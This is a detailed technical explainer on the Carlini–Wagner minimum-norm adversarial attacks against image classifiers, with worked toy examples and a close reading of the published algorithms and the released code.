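# The Carlini–Wagner L0 and L∞ attacks, and the L1 attacks built on them

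## Distance measures and the L2 attack that the other attacks build on

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. Usually it is a photograph whose pixel values have been changed too little for a person to notice. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) coined the term. In one of its demonstrations, the image classifier AlexNet labelled a set of assorted pictures as ostriches after each had been minutely altered. Researchers call a procedure for finding such changes an attack, and they use attacks mainly to measure how small a change is enough to fool a classifier. An attack that succeeds with a change of some size does not show that every smaller change would fail, so a weak attack makes a fragile classifier look robust.

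Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, published three attacks. Each minimises a different measure of the change: the number of pixels changed (L0), the Euclidean length of the change (L2) or the largest change to any single pixel (L∞). The paper contains no L1 attack. A "thresholded L1 search" credited to Carlini and Wagner is their L∞ attack misnamed, since that attack repeatedly lowers a threshold on how much any pixel may change. The mistake probably arose because the attack's penalty adds up the amounts by which pixels exceed the threshold, and the L1 distance is also a sum of amounts. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists L0, L2 and L∞ for the Carlini–Wagner attack in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, found little existing work on L1 and created an attack by adding an L1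 penalty to the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack. Vakanski (2024), in the lecture *Evasion Attacks against White-box Machine Learning Models*, credits the attacks in the same way.

All three Carlini–Wagner attacks assume white-box access: the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters and can compute how its outputs respond to each pixel. They are also targeted, so the attacker must produce a specific wrong class chosen in advance, whereas an untargeted attack may produce any wrong class. Carlini and Wagner preferred the harder, targeted task because an untargeted attack can succeed without changing the image if the classifier already gets it wrong, as a classifier with 80% accuracy does for a fifth of its inputs. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) uses the term minimum-norm for attacks like these, which seek the smallest change that succeeds, and fixed-budget for attacks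 that seek the largest possible error within a preset limit on the size of the change.

### Four distances

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, with one number per pixel in a grey image and three per pixel in a colour image. If x is the original list and the perturbation δ is the list of changes, the altered image is x + δ. In a grey image of four pixels, the perturbation (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0) brightens the first pixel, darkens the third and leaves the other two unchanged. The table compares it with a perturbation that brightens all four pixels by 0.25.

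| Distance | What it measures | (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of pixels changed | 2 | 4 |
| L1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| L2 | square root of the sum of the squared changes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| L∞ | largest absolute change | 0.4 | 0.25 |

The two perturbations are the same size under L2. The concentrated one is smaller under L0 and L1, and the spread-out one is smaller under L∞. This pattern holds generally, and Cinà and colleagues order the four distances from L0, which gives the sparsest perturbations, to L∞, which gives the densest.

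For colour images, L0 can count either pixels or individual colour values. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel as changed if any of its three colour values differs. The code in Carlini (2016), *l0_attack.py*, does the same by default. It has a setting that counts each colour channel separately, but the comments mark it as not recommended. Some later papers do count channels separately, which can triple the L0 distance for the same perturbation.

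Carlini and Wagner concede that none of these distances matches human perception exactly. They claim only that two images close enough under any of L0, L2 and L∞ will look alike, so a defence should at least withstand attacks under each.

### From a condition to a penalty

The L2 attack comes first because the L0 attack runs it as a subroutine and the L∞ attack reuses most of its parts. The problem it addresses is easy to state. Given x and a target class t, find the δ that solves

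minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to C(x + δ) = t and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ,

where C(x + δ) is the class that the model assigns and n is the number of pixel values. The trouble lies in the condition on the class. C jumps from one label to another and is constant in between, so its derivative carries no information about which way to move the pixels.

Szegedy and colleagues had already met this obstacle and had traded the condition for a penalty. They minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the network's ordinary loss for the target class, and searched over the weight for the closest image that succeeded. They also noted the price. The method would give the exact answer if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys to get stuck in), but for neural networks it gives an approximation. Carlini and Wagner kept the plan and replaced most of the components. Their general form is

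minimise D(x, x + δ) + c · f(x + δ) subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ.

Here D is the distance and f is an attack loss, which is zero or less when the model assigns class t and positive otherwise. The trade-off constant c sets the weight of the attack loss relative to the distance. The L2 attack uses the squared length ‖δ‖₂² as D because it has the same smallest solution as the length but a smoother derivative near zero.

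Most of the improvement comes from the choice of f. A classifier's last step, the softmax, turns a list of raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The raw scores are the logits, written Z(x')ᵢ for class i of an image x', and the Carlini–Wagner loss uses them directly:

f(x') = max( max over i ≠ t of Z(x')ᵢ − Z(x')ₜ , −κ ).

The first part of f is the margin by which the highest other logit exceeds the target's. If the target's logit is 3 and the highest other logit is 7, f is 4. When the two are equal, f is 0. The confidence parameter, κ, sets how far f can fall below 0. With κ = 0, which Carlini and Wagner used for their main attacks, f stays at 0 however high the target's logit climbs, and from then on only the distance term affects the search. With κ = 5, f keeps falling until the target's logit is 5 above all the others, so the attack returns an image that is farther from the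 original and misclassified more firmly. Such images are more likely to fool a second model as well. In Carlini (2016), *l2_attack.py*, the loss appears as max(0, other − target + κ), which equals f plus κ and so has its minimum in the same place. The code requires a model whose prediction function stops before the softmax, as Carlini (2016) explains in *nn robust attacks*, the paper's repository.

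### Why logits

Carlini and Wagner chose this loss after trying seven candidates. In the first version of their paper, they tested each on 1,000 random instances, using an untargeted form meant to make the correct class less likely. The logit loss found adversarial examples every time, at an average L2 distance of 1.11. Cross-entropy, the standard training loss and the one earlier attacks had mostly used, also succeeded every time, but at an average distance of 2.03. Three losses built on softmax probabilities without a logarithm succeeded in only 53% to 78% of cases.

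A two-class example shows the problem with cross-entropy. Let g be the correct class's logit minus the other class's logit. The logit loss falls by one unit for each unit that g falls, at every point in the search. The correct class has probability 1/(1 + e^(−g)). An attack that uses cross-entropy against the correct class minimises the logarithm of this probability, whose slope with respect to g is one minus the probability. At g = 10 the slope is about 0.000045, so the constant c has to be some 22,000 times larger than for the logit loss to give the attack term the same gradient with respect to the pixels. As g approaches 0, the slope rises to 0.5, and with the same c the attack term far outweighs the distance term. Gradient descent then follows whichever direction lowers f fastest, regardless of the distance travelled, which Carlini and Wagner describe as overly greedy.

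Cross-entropy used in this way also has no lower bound. After the model has changed its answer, the loss can still drop a long way if the image moves farther from x, so descent ends at adversarial examples that are very strong but needlessly distant. The max in the Carlini–Wagner loss prevents this by setting a lower bound.

The case for logits is a little narrower than it sounds. If the cross-entropy is on the target class instead, its slope is close to 1 at the start, so the objection about a vanishing gradient mostly doesn't apply in exact arithmetic. One of the seven candidates also used probabilities and did as well as the logits, averaging 1.11 with no failures. It took the negative logarithm of one minus the correct class's probability (plus a constant). For large g, that expression is almost equal to g plus a constant, because the logarithm undoes the softmax and leaves the difference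 of logits. The important property seems to be a steady slope, and logits are the simplest way to get one. According to Cinà and colleagues, most attacks now use one of three losses: the difference of logits, a ratio version of it, or cross-entropy. A fixed-budget attack has no c to balance, so much of the objection to cross-entropy doesn't apply there.

### Pixel limits, the optimiser and the search for c

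The altered image still has to be an image, with every value between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner considered clipping the values after each step, but this interferes with optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next, because the image changes between steps in a way the optimiser has not accounted for. Clipping only inside f has another defect: a pixel can drift well past the limit, where f no longer responds to it. Their solution was to optimise a new variable u (they call it w) that determines the pixel through

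xᵢ + δᵢ = ½(tanh(uᵢ) + 1).

The value of tanh is always between −1 and 1, so the pixel stays between 0 and 1 for any value of u. In the test of seven losses, the method of keeping pixels in this range mattered less than the choice of loss. With the logit loss, the average distance was 1.11 for the tanh variable, 1.16 for clipping inside f and 1.27 for clipping after each step.

A black pixel would need u to be minus infinity. Carlini's code avoids this by shrinking the pixel values slightly before inverting the tanh, which starts a black pixel at about u = −7.6. The tanh curve is nearly flat there, so the pixel changes by only about half a millionth per unit of u. Adam, the optimiser Carlini and Wagner chose, can still move such a pixel because it scales each variable's step by the recent size of that variable's gradient. They also tried plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum.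 All three found solutions of the same quality, but Adam converged nearly ten times faster. They ran Adam for 10,000 steps for each value of c, although 1,000 were usually enough to come within 5% of the best result.

The constant c still has to be chosen. At c = 0 the attack leaves the image unchanged, since the distance is already zero. At very large c the search becomes greedy, even with a good loss. Carlini and Wagner tested values of c from 0.01 to 1,000,000 with one of the probability-based losses. The attack rarely succeeded when c was below 1, gave stable distances when c was between 1 and 100, and became less effective above that. They use the smallest c that succeeds, which gave a distance within 5% of the best obtainable at any c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%. Carlini's code starts at c = 0.001 and multiplies c by 10 until an attack succeeds. It then repeatedly tries the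 midpoint between the highest c known to fail and the lowest known to succeed. By default, the code does nine runs in total and returns the closest successful image from any of them.

Carlini and Wagner call the penalised problem equivalent to the original one, in the sense that some value of c makes their best solutions coincide. Vakanski tells students that it only approximates the original. They differ mostly in what they assume about the optimiser. With a loss that stops at zero, a large enough c does make the true minimum of the sum solve the original problem, but gradient descent on a neural network is not guaranteed to find that minimum. In the first version of the paper, restarting the descent from several random points near the image cut the L2 distance by 12% on average, which is some evidence that a single descent falls short.

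In the last step, the attack multiplies each pixel by 255 and rounds it, because the optimiser works with continuous values while image files store whole numbers from 0 to 255. Rounding hardly mattered for older attacks that moved pixels by 10% of their range, but the Carlini–Wagner perturbations can be small enough for rounding to undo them. When that happens, a greedy search tries to make the attack work again by changing one pixel at a time, using only whole-number values.

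### Four pixels worked by hand

A toy problem makes the pieces concrete, and the other attacks can run on it too. Take an image of four black pixels, x = (0, 0, 0, 0), each of which can rise to 1, and let the attack loss be

f = max(5 − w·δ, 0), with w = (4, 3, 2, 1).

The example uses a two-class linear model with κ = 0, in which the wrong class starts 5 logits behind. Raising the first pixel from 0 to 1 narrows the gap by 4 logits, and doing the same to the second, third and fourth pixels narrows it by 3, 2 and 1 respectively. A perturbation δ succeeds when w·δ = 4δ₁ + 3δ₂ + 2δ₃ + δ₄ reaches 5.

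For the L2 distance the answer follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality: w·δ can never exceed ‖w‖₂ times ‖δ‖₂. Since ‖w‖₂² = 16 + 9 + 4 + 1 = 30, any successful perturbation has a length of at least 5/√30, or about 0.91. Only a perturbation that points in exactly the direction of w attains this bound. Setting δ = s·w gives w·δ = 30s, which equals 5 when s = 1/6, and so

δ = 5w/30 = (0.67, 0.50, 0.33, 0.17).

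Every entry lies between 0 and 1, so the pixel limits have no effect. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives the general formula for the smallest L2 change under a linear classifier, which moves the image in a straight line to the decision boundary. The L2 attack changes all four pixels in proportion to how much each one helps, including the fourth, which helps very little.

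The penalised version reaches the same point if c is large enough. While the attack is failing, the sum to minimise is ‖δ‖₂² + c(5 − w·δ), which has its minimum at δ = cw/2. At that point w·δ = 15c, which is less than 5 when c is below 1/3. At c = 1/3 the minimum is at w/6, and it stays there for any larger c, because f cannot go below 0 and moving further would only add distance. If each run found its exact minimum, the nine runs in Carlini's code would fail at c = 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, succeed at 1 and 0.55, fail at 0.325, and then succeed at about 0.438, 0.381 and 0.353, approaching 1/3 from above. With a linear model, all the successful runs return the same image. With a real network they can return different images, so the code keeps the one closest to the original.

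Rounding can make the attack fail even in this example. On the 0 to 255 scale, the solution is (170, 127.5, 85, 42.5). Rounding both half-levels down gives w·δ = 1273/255, or about 4.99, which is slightly too small for the attack to succeed. Raising the second pixel by one level fixes this, but raising the fourth by one level is not enough.

### Where the recipe breaks down

Gradient descent suits the L2 distance because every changed pixel contributes to the gradient. The gradient of ‖δ‖₂² is 2δ, which is (1.33, 1.00, 0.67, 0.33) at the solution above. The distance term therefore pulls each changed pixel back towards its original value, and pulls hardest on the pixels that have changed most.

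With L∞ in its place, the derivative at the same point is (1, 0, 0, 0), because L∞ depends only on the largest entry. The distance term reduces only the change to the first pixel. The change to the second can grow until it becomes the largest, and then the term reduces that one instead. Carlini and Wagner tried minimising ‖δ‖∞ + c·f and found that descent soon oscillated between two poor solutions. Their L∞ attack replaces the maximum with a penalty on every pixel whose change exceeds a threshold.

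The L0 distance has no useful gradient. The solution above changes four pixels. Shrinking its fourth entry from 0.17 to 0.01 leaves the count at four, and the count drops to three only when the entry is exactly 0. The derivative with respect to that entry is therefore zero everywhere except at 0, where the count jumps and the derivative doesn't exist. Gradient descent on the count plus c·f would follow the gradient of f alone and would have no gradient returning unhelpful pixels to their original values. Trying every combination is also impractical, since even a 28-by-28 image of a handwritten digit has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible sets of pixels to change. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack instead runs the L2 attack repeatedly to find which pixels matter, freezing some of the least useful ones after each success.

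## The L0 attack: freezing pixels until the attack fails

The L0 attack starts from an L2 solution that changes nearly every pixel a little. It then repeatedly freezes a pixel at its original value and reruns the L2 attack, which compensates by changing the remaining pixels more. When the L2 attack can no longer fool the classifier, the L0 attack returns the last image that fooled it.

### The published algorithm

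Carlini and Wagner call the pixels that the attack may still change the allowed set. Every other pixel keeps its original value. The attack proceeds as follows:

1. Put every pixel in the allowed set.
2. Run the L2 attack, changing only allowed pixels. Start with a very small trade-off constant, such as c = 0.0001, and double it after each failure until the attack succeeds or c passes a limit such as 10¹⁰.
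3. If the attack has failed at every c, stop and return the most recent successful image.
4. Otherwise take the successful perturbation δ and compute g = ∇f(x + δ), the gradient of the attack loss at the altered image.
5. Freeze the pixel i with the smallest product gᵢ·δᵢ, which means removing it from the allowed set for good.
6. Go back to step 2, starting the descent from the image just found.

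The product gᵢδᵢ in step 5 estimates how much of the change in f comes from pixel i. The gradient gᵢ is the rate at which f changes with the pixel, and δᵢ is how far the pixel has moved. The estimate is exact for a linear model and a first-order approximation for a neural network. Carlini and Wagner have some evidence that the approximation is reasonable. For the first 1,000 test images in each of two datasets, they traced the target class's logit along the straight line from the original image to its adversarial example. The logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9.

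The search for c is cruder than in the L2 attack, which repeatedly halves an interval to narrow down c. Doubling alone can end at a value almost twice as large as necessary. But it needs at most 47 values to get from 0.0001 to 10¹⁰, which helps because the L0 attack repeats the search in every round.

Step 6 is a warm start. Carlini and Wagner observed that the best solution with k pixels frozen is often very similar to the best solution with k + 1 frozen, so descent from the old solution needs few steps. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of attacks and defences, specifies that the newly frozen pixel must return to its original value before the new run begins, so that the starting point stays within the smaller allowed set. With warm starts, the whole L0 attack takes about as long as a single L2 run on the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small colour photographs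 of CIFAR-10. It is much slower on the larger photographs of ImageNet.

### Growing a set of pixels instead

Carlini and Wagner set out to improve on an earlier L0 attack, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA). JSMA starts with no changed pixels and, as *Feature Squeezing* (2017) describes it, repeatedly changes the pixels with the highest "saliency" until the classifier gives the target class or the number of changed pixels reaches a maximum. The Carlini–Wagner attack works in the opposite direction, starting with every pixel allowed to change and shrinking that set.

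The saliency scores come from the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every class's score with respect to every pixel. For each pair of pixels, JSMA computes α, the rate at which the target class's score rises when both pixels increase together, and β, the corresponding rate for the sum of all the other classes' scores. It considers only pairs with α > 0 and β < 0, and picks the one with the largest −α·β. It then sets both pixels fully on or fully off and recomputes the Jacobian.

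Searching over pairs lets one pixel compensate for the other's unwanted effect on the scores. Suppose that brightening p raises the target's score at a rate of 3 but also raises the other scores at a total rate of 1, while brightening q lowers the other scores at a total rate of 4 but also lowers the target's at a rate of 1. Neither pixel passes the test alone, but together they pass with α = 2 and β = −3. Carlini and Wagner report that JSMA's success rate drops dramatically without the search over pairs.

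Comparing pairs of pixels also makes JSMA slow on large images. A 28-by-28 digit has about 307,000 pairs, which a computer can check quickly. For Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier that takes 299-by-299 images with three colour values per pixel, Carlini and Wagner estimated that each step would take 2³⁶ operations, or about 69 billion, so they counted JSMA as failing on ImageNet. Their attack doesn't compare pairs, because one gradient gives the scores of all the pixels at once and the L2 attack already accounts for how the pixels act in combination.

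Another weakness of JSMA's score is that β gives every non-target class the same weight. Carlini and Wagner give the example of a pixel that would raise the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's logit by 15. JSMA would not change that pixel, even though the least likely class's logit may be so low that adding 15 makes no difference. The Carlini–Wagner attack would treat the pixel as useful, because its loss f depends only on the target's logit and the highest of the others.

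On small images, Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack was 2 to 10 times slower than JSMA, after they had made an existing JSMA implementation 50 times faster. They considered neither attack too slow for a real attacker, since none they tested took longer than a few minutes per image.

### Four pixels, frozen one at a time

In the toy problem with four black pixels, where w = (4, 3, 2, 1) and w·δ has to reach 5, the L2 attack returns (0.67, 0.50, 0.33, 0.17).

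Applied exactly as Carlini and Wagner printed it, step 5 freezes the wrong pixel here. Brightening a pixel lowers f, so every entry of g = −w is negative. The four products are −2.67, −1.50, −0.67 and −0.17. The smallest is −2.67, so the attack freezes pixel 1, which helps the most. The other three pixels can still succeed, with the changes (0, 1, 0.8, 0.4). Pixel 2 now has the most negative product, so the attack freezes it next. Pixels 3 and 4 can supply at most 3 between them, so the next round fails and the attack returns the three-pixel change.

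This is almost certainly a sign error. Carlini and Wagner explain that the product measures the reduction in f due to each pixel, and that the attack fixes pixels that don't have much effect on the output. The rule that matches this explanation freezes the pixel with the smallest reduction, where the reduction is −gᵢ·δᵢ. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* repeats the printed formula but describes the pixel it selects as the one with the least impact, so the error has passed into the secondary literature.

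With the sign corrected, the attack runs like this:

| Round | Allowed pixels | L2 solution | Reduction in f from each allowed pixel | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | (0.67, 0.50, 0.33, 0.17) | 2.67, 1.50, 0.67, 0.17 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | (0.69, 0.52, 0.34, 0) | 2.76, 1.55, 0.69 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 1, 2 | (0.80, 0.60, 0, 0) | 3.20, 1.80 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1 | none | none | none |

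The attack freezes pixel 4 after the first round, pixel 3 after the second and pixel 2 after the third. In the fourth round, pixel 1 would have to rise by 5/4 = 1.25, but it can rise by only 1. The result is therefore (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0), which changes two pixels. Two is the true minimum, because changing a single pixel contributes at most 4 of the required 5.

The table also shows why warm starts work. Returning pixel 4 to black after the first round leaves the attack only 0.17 short of success, so small increases in the other three pixels are enough to make it succeed again. Each round makes the remaining changes larger, and the L2 distance rises from 0.91 to 1.00 as the number of changed pixels halves. Carlini and Wagner note that their L0 perturbations on MNIST are visible, unlike most of their L2 ones.

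If each run finds its exact minimum, the attack succeeds only if c is at least 0.333 in the first round, 0.345 in the second and 0.4 in the third. Doubling c from 0.0001 gives 0.2048, which is too small for any of these rounds, and then 0.4096, which is large enough for all three. The fourth round fails at all 47 values of c, so it may well take the most computation, although its only result is that the attack stops.

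The formula has another problem with either sign. With κ = 0, f is flat once the attack has succeeded, so every product is zero and the pixels can't be ranked. The toy calculation avoided this by using the slope of f just before the attack succeeds. An implementation has to do something similar, for example by differentiating the logit margin without the lower bound.

### Why the size of the change is not enough

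Carlini and Wagner report in a footnote that a simpler rule, which ignores the gradient and freezes the pixel that has changed least, gives an L0 distance 1.5 times as high.

The four-pixel example cannot explain that difference, since both rules freeze the pixels in the same order. This holds for any exact L2 solution where the pixels are free to move either way. The gradients of the distance and attack terms must then cancel at each pixel, so 2δᵢ = −c·gᵢ. The reduction in f due to that pixel is therefore 2δᵢ²/c, which depends only on the size of the change, so the gradient adds no information.

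The two rules can select different pixels when one pixel has reached the limit of its range. Suppose a nearly white pixel has weight 10 and can rise by only 0.2, while three black pixels have weight 1 and can each rise by 1. The weighted changes must total 2.7. The L2 solution raises the nearly white pixel to its limit, which contributes 2, and splits the remaining 0.7 equally among the black pixels, so each rises by about 0.23. The nearly white pixel therefore changes least but contributes most of the total.

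If the attack ranks pixels by size of change, it freezes the strong pixel. The other three then have to rise by 0.9 each, and since no two of them are enough, the attack returns all three. If it ranks by the product, it freezes two of the weak pixels in turn and returns the strong one and the remaining weak one. The ratio of three pixels to two happens to match the factor of 1.5 in the footnote. Real images, particularly in MNIST, have many pixels at or near pure black and white, so limits of this kind probably explain part of the measured difference. Incomplete descent, which leaves some pixels away from the balance point, could explain more of it.

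### When the attack freezes the wrong pixel

The product is a better guide than the size of the change, but it still measures only what a pixel contributes to one solution. The L2 attack tends to find solutions that spread the change over many pixels, so a pixel that contributes little to such a solution might have been enough for a successful attack on its own.

A two-pixel example shows how the attack can change more pixels than necessary. Pixel A has weight 4 and starts at mid-grey, so it can rise by 0.5. Pixel B has weight 3 and starts at black, so it can rise by 1. The attack succeeds if the weighted sum of the changes reaches 3. With w = (4, 3), the L2 solution is 3w/25, or (0.48, 0.36), which is within both limits. A contributes 4 × 0.48 = 1.92 and B contributes 3 × 0.36 = 1.08, so the attack freezes B. The next round fails because A alone can contribute at most 4 × 0.5 = 2, and the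 attack returns the earlier solution, which changes both pixels. Changing only B would have worked, since raising it to white contributes exactly 3.

The error comes from using the best L2 solution to decide which pixels to freeze when the goal is to minimise L0 distance. Neither the curvature of a neural network nor poor optimisation causes it, because the weights in this example are fixed and the L2 attack finds its exact solution every time. JSMA does no better on this problem, because it has only one pair of pixels to choose and changes both.

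Carlini and Wagner write that their attack finds a "minimal (but possibly not minimum)" set of pixels. In mathematics, a minimum set has the fewest members possible, whereas a set is minimal if removing any of its members would make it fail. The two-pixel result is neither, because the attack could remove A and still succeed with B. The attack misses this because it stops when freezing the lowest-scoring pixel makes it fail, without trying the others.

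A modified attack could find a minimal set, meaning one from which no pixel can be removed. After a failure it would unfreeze the pixel, mark it as essential and freeze the pixel with the next lowest score, stopping only when every remaining pixel was marked. In the example it would unfreeze B, freeze A and succeed. If the L2 attack always succeeded when success was possible, one test per pixel would be enough, because a pixel that is essential when many others are available is still essential when fewer are. The modified attack would go through a failed round for every pixel in the final set, and failed rounds take more computation than successful ones.

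Even this version would sometimes miss the minimum. With a third pixel identical to A, the L2 solution changes the two copies of A by 0.29 each and B by 0.22, for contributions of 1.17, 1.17 and 0.66. The attack freezes B and then succeeds by changing the two copies of A by 0.375 each. Neither copy can reach 3 alone, so the modified attack would stop with two pixels, although B alone would be enough.

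For a linear model, another method easily finds the right answer: rank the pixels by weight times the distance each can move, which gives 2 for A and 3 for B, and take them from the top until the total is large enough. A neural network has no such fixed ranking, because the weight of each pixel depends on the values of the others. Finding the true minimum is NP-hard in general.

The Carlini–Wagner attack never unfreezes a pixel. Later attacks reduce the damage from a bad choice by allowing pixels to return. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) describes how Sparse-RS swaps some of the changed pixels for randomly chosen new ones, sets these to random extreme values, and keeps the result only if the loss falls. With a budget of one pixel in the A and B problem, a search that began with A could move to B once it tried B at white.

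The attack can also change too many pixels for a less visible reason, which is that gradient descent gets stuck. It treats a failed run as a sign that the remaining pixels cannot produce an adversarial example, but on a neural network the descent may have stopped in a poor local minimum. A high pixel count could therefore mean that the classifier is robust, that an early freeze was a mistake, or that the final descent got stuck.

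### How the released code ranks the pixels

The L0 script that Carlini released departs from the printed algorithm in several ways, and some of them affect which pixels it freezes.

Carlini's code avoids the sign problem by multiplying the absolute change to each pixel by the absolute value of a gradient and freezing the pixels with the smallest products. In the four-pixel problem, this gives the intended order of 4, 3, 2. Using absolute values differs from correcting the sign only when a pixel's change works against the attack. With a corrected sign, the code would freeze such a pixel immediately. With absolute values, it is more likely to keep the pixel if the harmful contribution is large. This can happen because the code does not wait for an exact L2 solution, where no pixel's change would work against the attack.

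The code stops each descent at the first image that succeeds, meaning that the target's logit exceeds all the others by about 0.01, a small built-in confidence margin. If the old image still fools the model after the latest freeze, the code accepts it without improving it and moves on to the next freeze. These shortcuts reduce the computation in each round, but they also mean that the L2 attack inside the L0 code often returns a perturbation that succeeds without being minimal, so the balance between change and gradient described above need not hold.

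The way the attack sets c also saves time. It starts c at 0.001, doubles it after each failure and stops when it reaches 2,000,000. Each round starts with the value that worked in the round before, and by default the code never lowers it. In the four-pixel problem, c would reach 0.512 in the first round and stay there until the fourth. The fourth round would then try 22 values of c, with up to 1,000 descent steps for each.

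Freezing several pixels at a time makes the largest difference in speed. In each round, the code freezes pixels in order of score, starting with the lowest. It stops after freezing a pixel with a score above 0.01, or once the number frozen in that round reaches 0.3 times the square root of the number of pixels changed. (The variable for the number frozen is misleadingly named "equal_count".) It freezes at least one pixel every round. With all 784 pixels of a digit changed, it can freeze up to 9 per round; with 100 changed, up to 3; with 11 or fewer, only 1. If the score limit never ended a round early, a digit would take about 150 rounds instead of nearly 800, and an image of 299 by 299 pixels would take a little under 2,000 instead of about 89,000.

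Freezing pixels in batches further weakens the claim that the result is minimal. The cap allows freezing two pixels per round when between 12 and 44 pixels are changed, a range that includes the attack's average of 16 on MNIST. If the attack fails after freezing two pixels, it might have succeeded after freezing only one of them, but the code returns the last success without checking.

Villalba (2020), in *Source code for hyperion.torch.adv_attacks.carlini_wagner_l0*, adapted the attack at Johns Hopkins University for use on speech as well as images. According to a comment in the code, the fixed limit of 0.01 removes one sample at a time and is "not feasible for speech". Villalba's version instead stops at half the highest score in the round, and raises the cap to half the number of samples changed. This avoids removing samples one at a time, but makes the steps much coarser. If a round fails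 after freezing a large share of the samples, the version returned could contain many unnecessary changes.

### What the score measures after success

The paper uses the gradient of f with respect to the pixels, while Carlini's code uses the gradient of the whole objective, c·f plus the squared L2 distance, with respect to the variable u inside the tanh. The consequences that follow are inferences from reading the code, not results from running it.

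The code computes this gradient at an image that has just succeeded. Its version of f is normally exactly 0 there, and flat, because descent rarely lands in the narrow band just above 0 that also counts as success. The attack term then contributes nothing to the gradient, and only the distance term remains. For a grey image with pixel value v, the derivative of the squared distance with respect to the pixel is 2δ, and the derivative of the pixel with respect to u is 2v(1 − v). Multiplying both by the size of the change gives the score:

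score = 4δ²·v(1 − v).

This formula has no term for the classifier. The classifier still influences the score because it shaped δ during the descent, but the score no longer depends on how strongly the classifier currently responds to the pixel. The ranking is close to the simpler rule that Carlini and Wagner rejected in their footnote, with an extra factor that depends on brightness.

That factor shrinks to zero at pure black and pure white. A pixel raised from black to within 0.25% of white scores about 0.01, the same as a pixel brightened by only 0.14. Among pixels that start black, those at three-quarters of full brightness score highest. The code may therefore freeze a pixel early because the attack has changed it as much as it can.

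The example with one strong, nearly white pixel shows how this can go wrong. At the L2 solution, the three weak pixels score about 0.04 each, while the strong pixel scores at most about 0.005, wherever it ends up between 0.8 and 1. The code would therefore freeze the strong pixel first and return the three weak ones. Ranking by size of change leads to the same mistake.

In other cases the distortion does no harm or even helps. The code still solves the four-pixel problem correctly, although the scores in the third round are close, at 0.41 for pixel 1 and 0.35 for pixel 2. In the A and B problem, A ends at 0.98 and scores 0.02, while B scores 0.12. The code would correctly freeze A, but B alone would then fall just short of the extra 0.01 margin the code requires. If the required total were 2.9 instead of 3, B would succeed and the code would find the one-pixel answer that the published rule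 misses.

For colour images, the code by default adds up the changes to a pixel's three colour values before taking the absolute value. If red rises by 0.3 and blue falls by 0.3, the score is zero however much the model depends on that pixel, so the pixel will be among the first to be frozen. Villalba prevents this cancellation by taking the absolute value of each colour's change before adding. The Carlini code's separate-channels setting also avoids it.

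The code's successes are still valid, because each returned image fools the model and anyone can count the pixels that differ. A poor ranking can only make the attack stop with more changed pixels than necessary. An implementation that differentiated the logit margin directly, ranked pixels by reduction in f, and retried after a failure might therefore find smaller sets on the same models.

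## The L∞ attack: lowering a limit on the change to any pixel

Like the L0 attack, the L∞ attack runs in rounds, each harder than the one before. It lets every pixel change in every round, rather than freezing some, and keeps lowering the limit on how much any pixel may change. It stops when it can no longer fool the classifier within that limit.

### Why minimising the largest change goes in circles

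Minimising c·f + ‖δ‖∞ fails because the distance term penalises only the largest change. Carlini and Wagner illustrate this with two pixels whose changes are 0.5 and 0.5 − ε, where ε is tiny. One step can lower the first change and leave the second larger, and the next step can reverse this.

A small calculation shows the cycle. Suppose two pixels help the attack equally and their changes must add up to 1, so that f = max(1 − δ₁ − δ₂, 0). The best solution is (0.5, 0.5). With c = 0.6 and a step size of 0.1, each step of plain gradient descent lowers the larger change by 0.04 and raises the smaller one by 0.06 while the attack is failing. When the attack succeeds, f is flat, and the next step just lowers the larger change by 0.1. Starting from (0.50, 0.46), the descent visits

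(0.46, 0.52), (0.52, 0.48), (0.42, 0.48), (0.48, 0.44), (0.44, 0.50)

and then arrives back at (0.50, 0.46). It repeats these six points forever, and the only one that succeeds has a largest change of 0.52.

Smaller steps would make the cycle smaller, and steps that shrank at a suitable rate would eventually reach (0.5, 0.5), because this toy objective is convex. But plain descent needs more steps as the number of pixels grows, because once an attack has succeeded, each step lowers only the largest entry. If all 784 pixels of a digit have changed by the same amount, lowering them all by one step size takes 784 steps, even if the attack term never interferes. An Inception v3 image has 268,203 colour values, so it would take that many steps.

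### A penalty on every pixel above the threshold

Carlini and Wagner's solution is to choose a threshold τ and penalise every pixel that has moved farther than that. With an absolute value that the paper leaves out, each round solves

minimise c·f(x + δ) + Σᵢ max(|δᵢ| − τ, 0).

Only entries above τ add to the sum, each by its excess over τ. If τ is 0.4, the changes of 0.5 and 0.5 − ε are both over the limit, and the penalty has a slope of 1 for each, so one step of gradient descent pushes both down. The same step pushes down every other change over the limit, even if there are thousands.

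The L∞ attack does not penalize changes below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.4, a pixel that has changed by 0.3 is not pulled back towards its original value, as it would be in the L2 attack. This suits the L∞ distance, which depends only on the largest change to any pixel. If one pixel has changed by 0.4, changing all the others by as much does not increase the distance.

Although the penalty is an L1 sum, the attack minimises L∞ because it uses the sum only to test whether any perturbation with every entry within τ can fool the classifier. If such a perturbation exists, both terms of the objective can reach zero together; otherwise, the objective stays above zero for every value of c.

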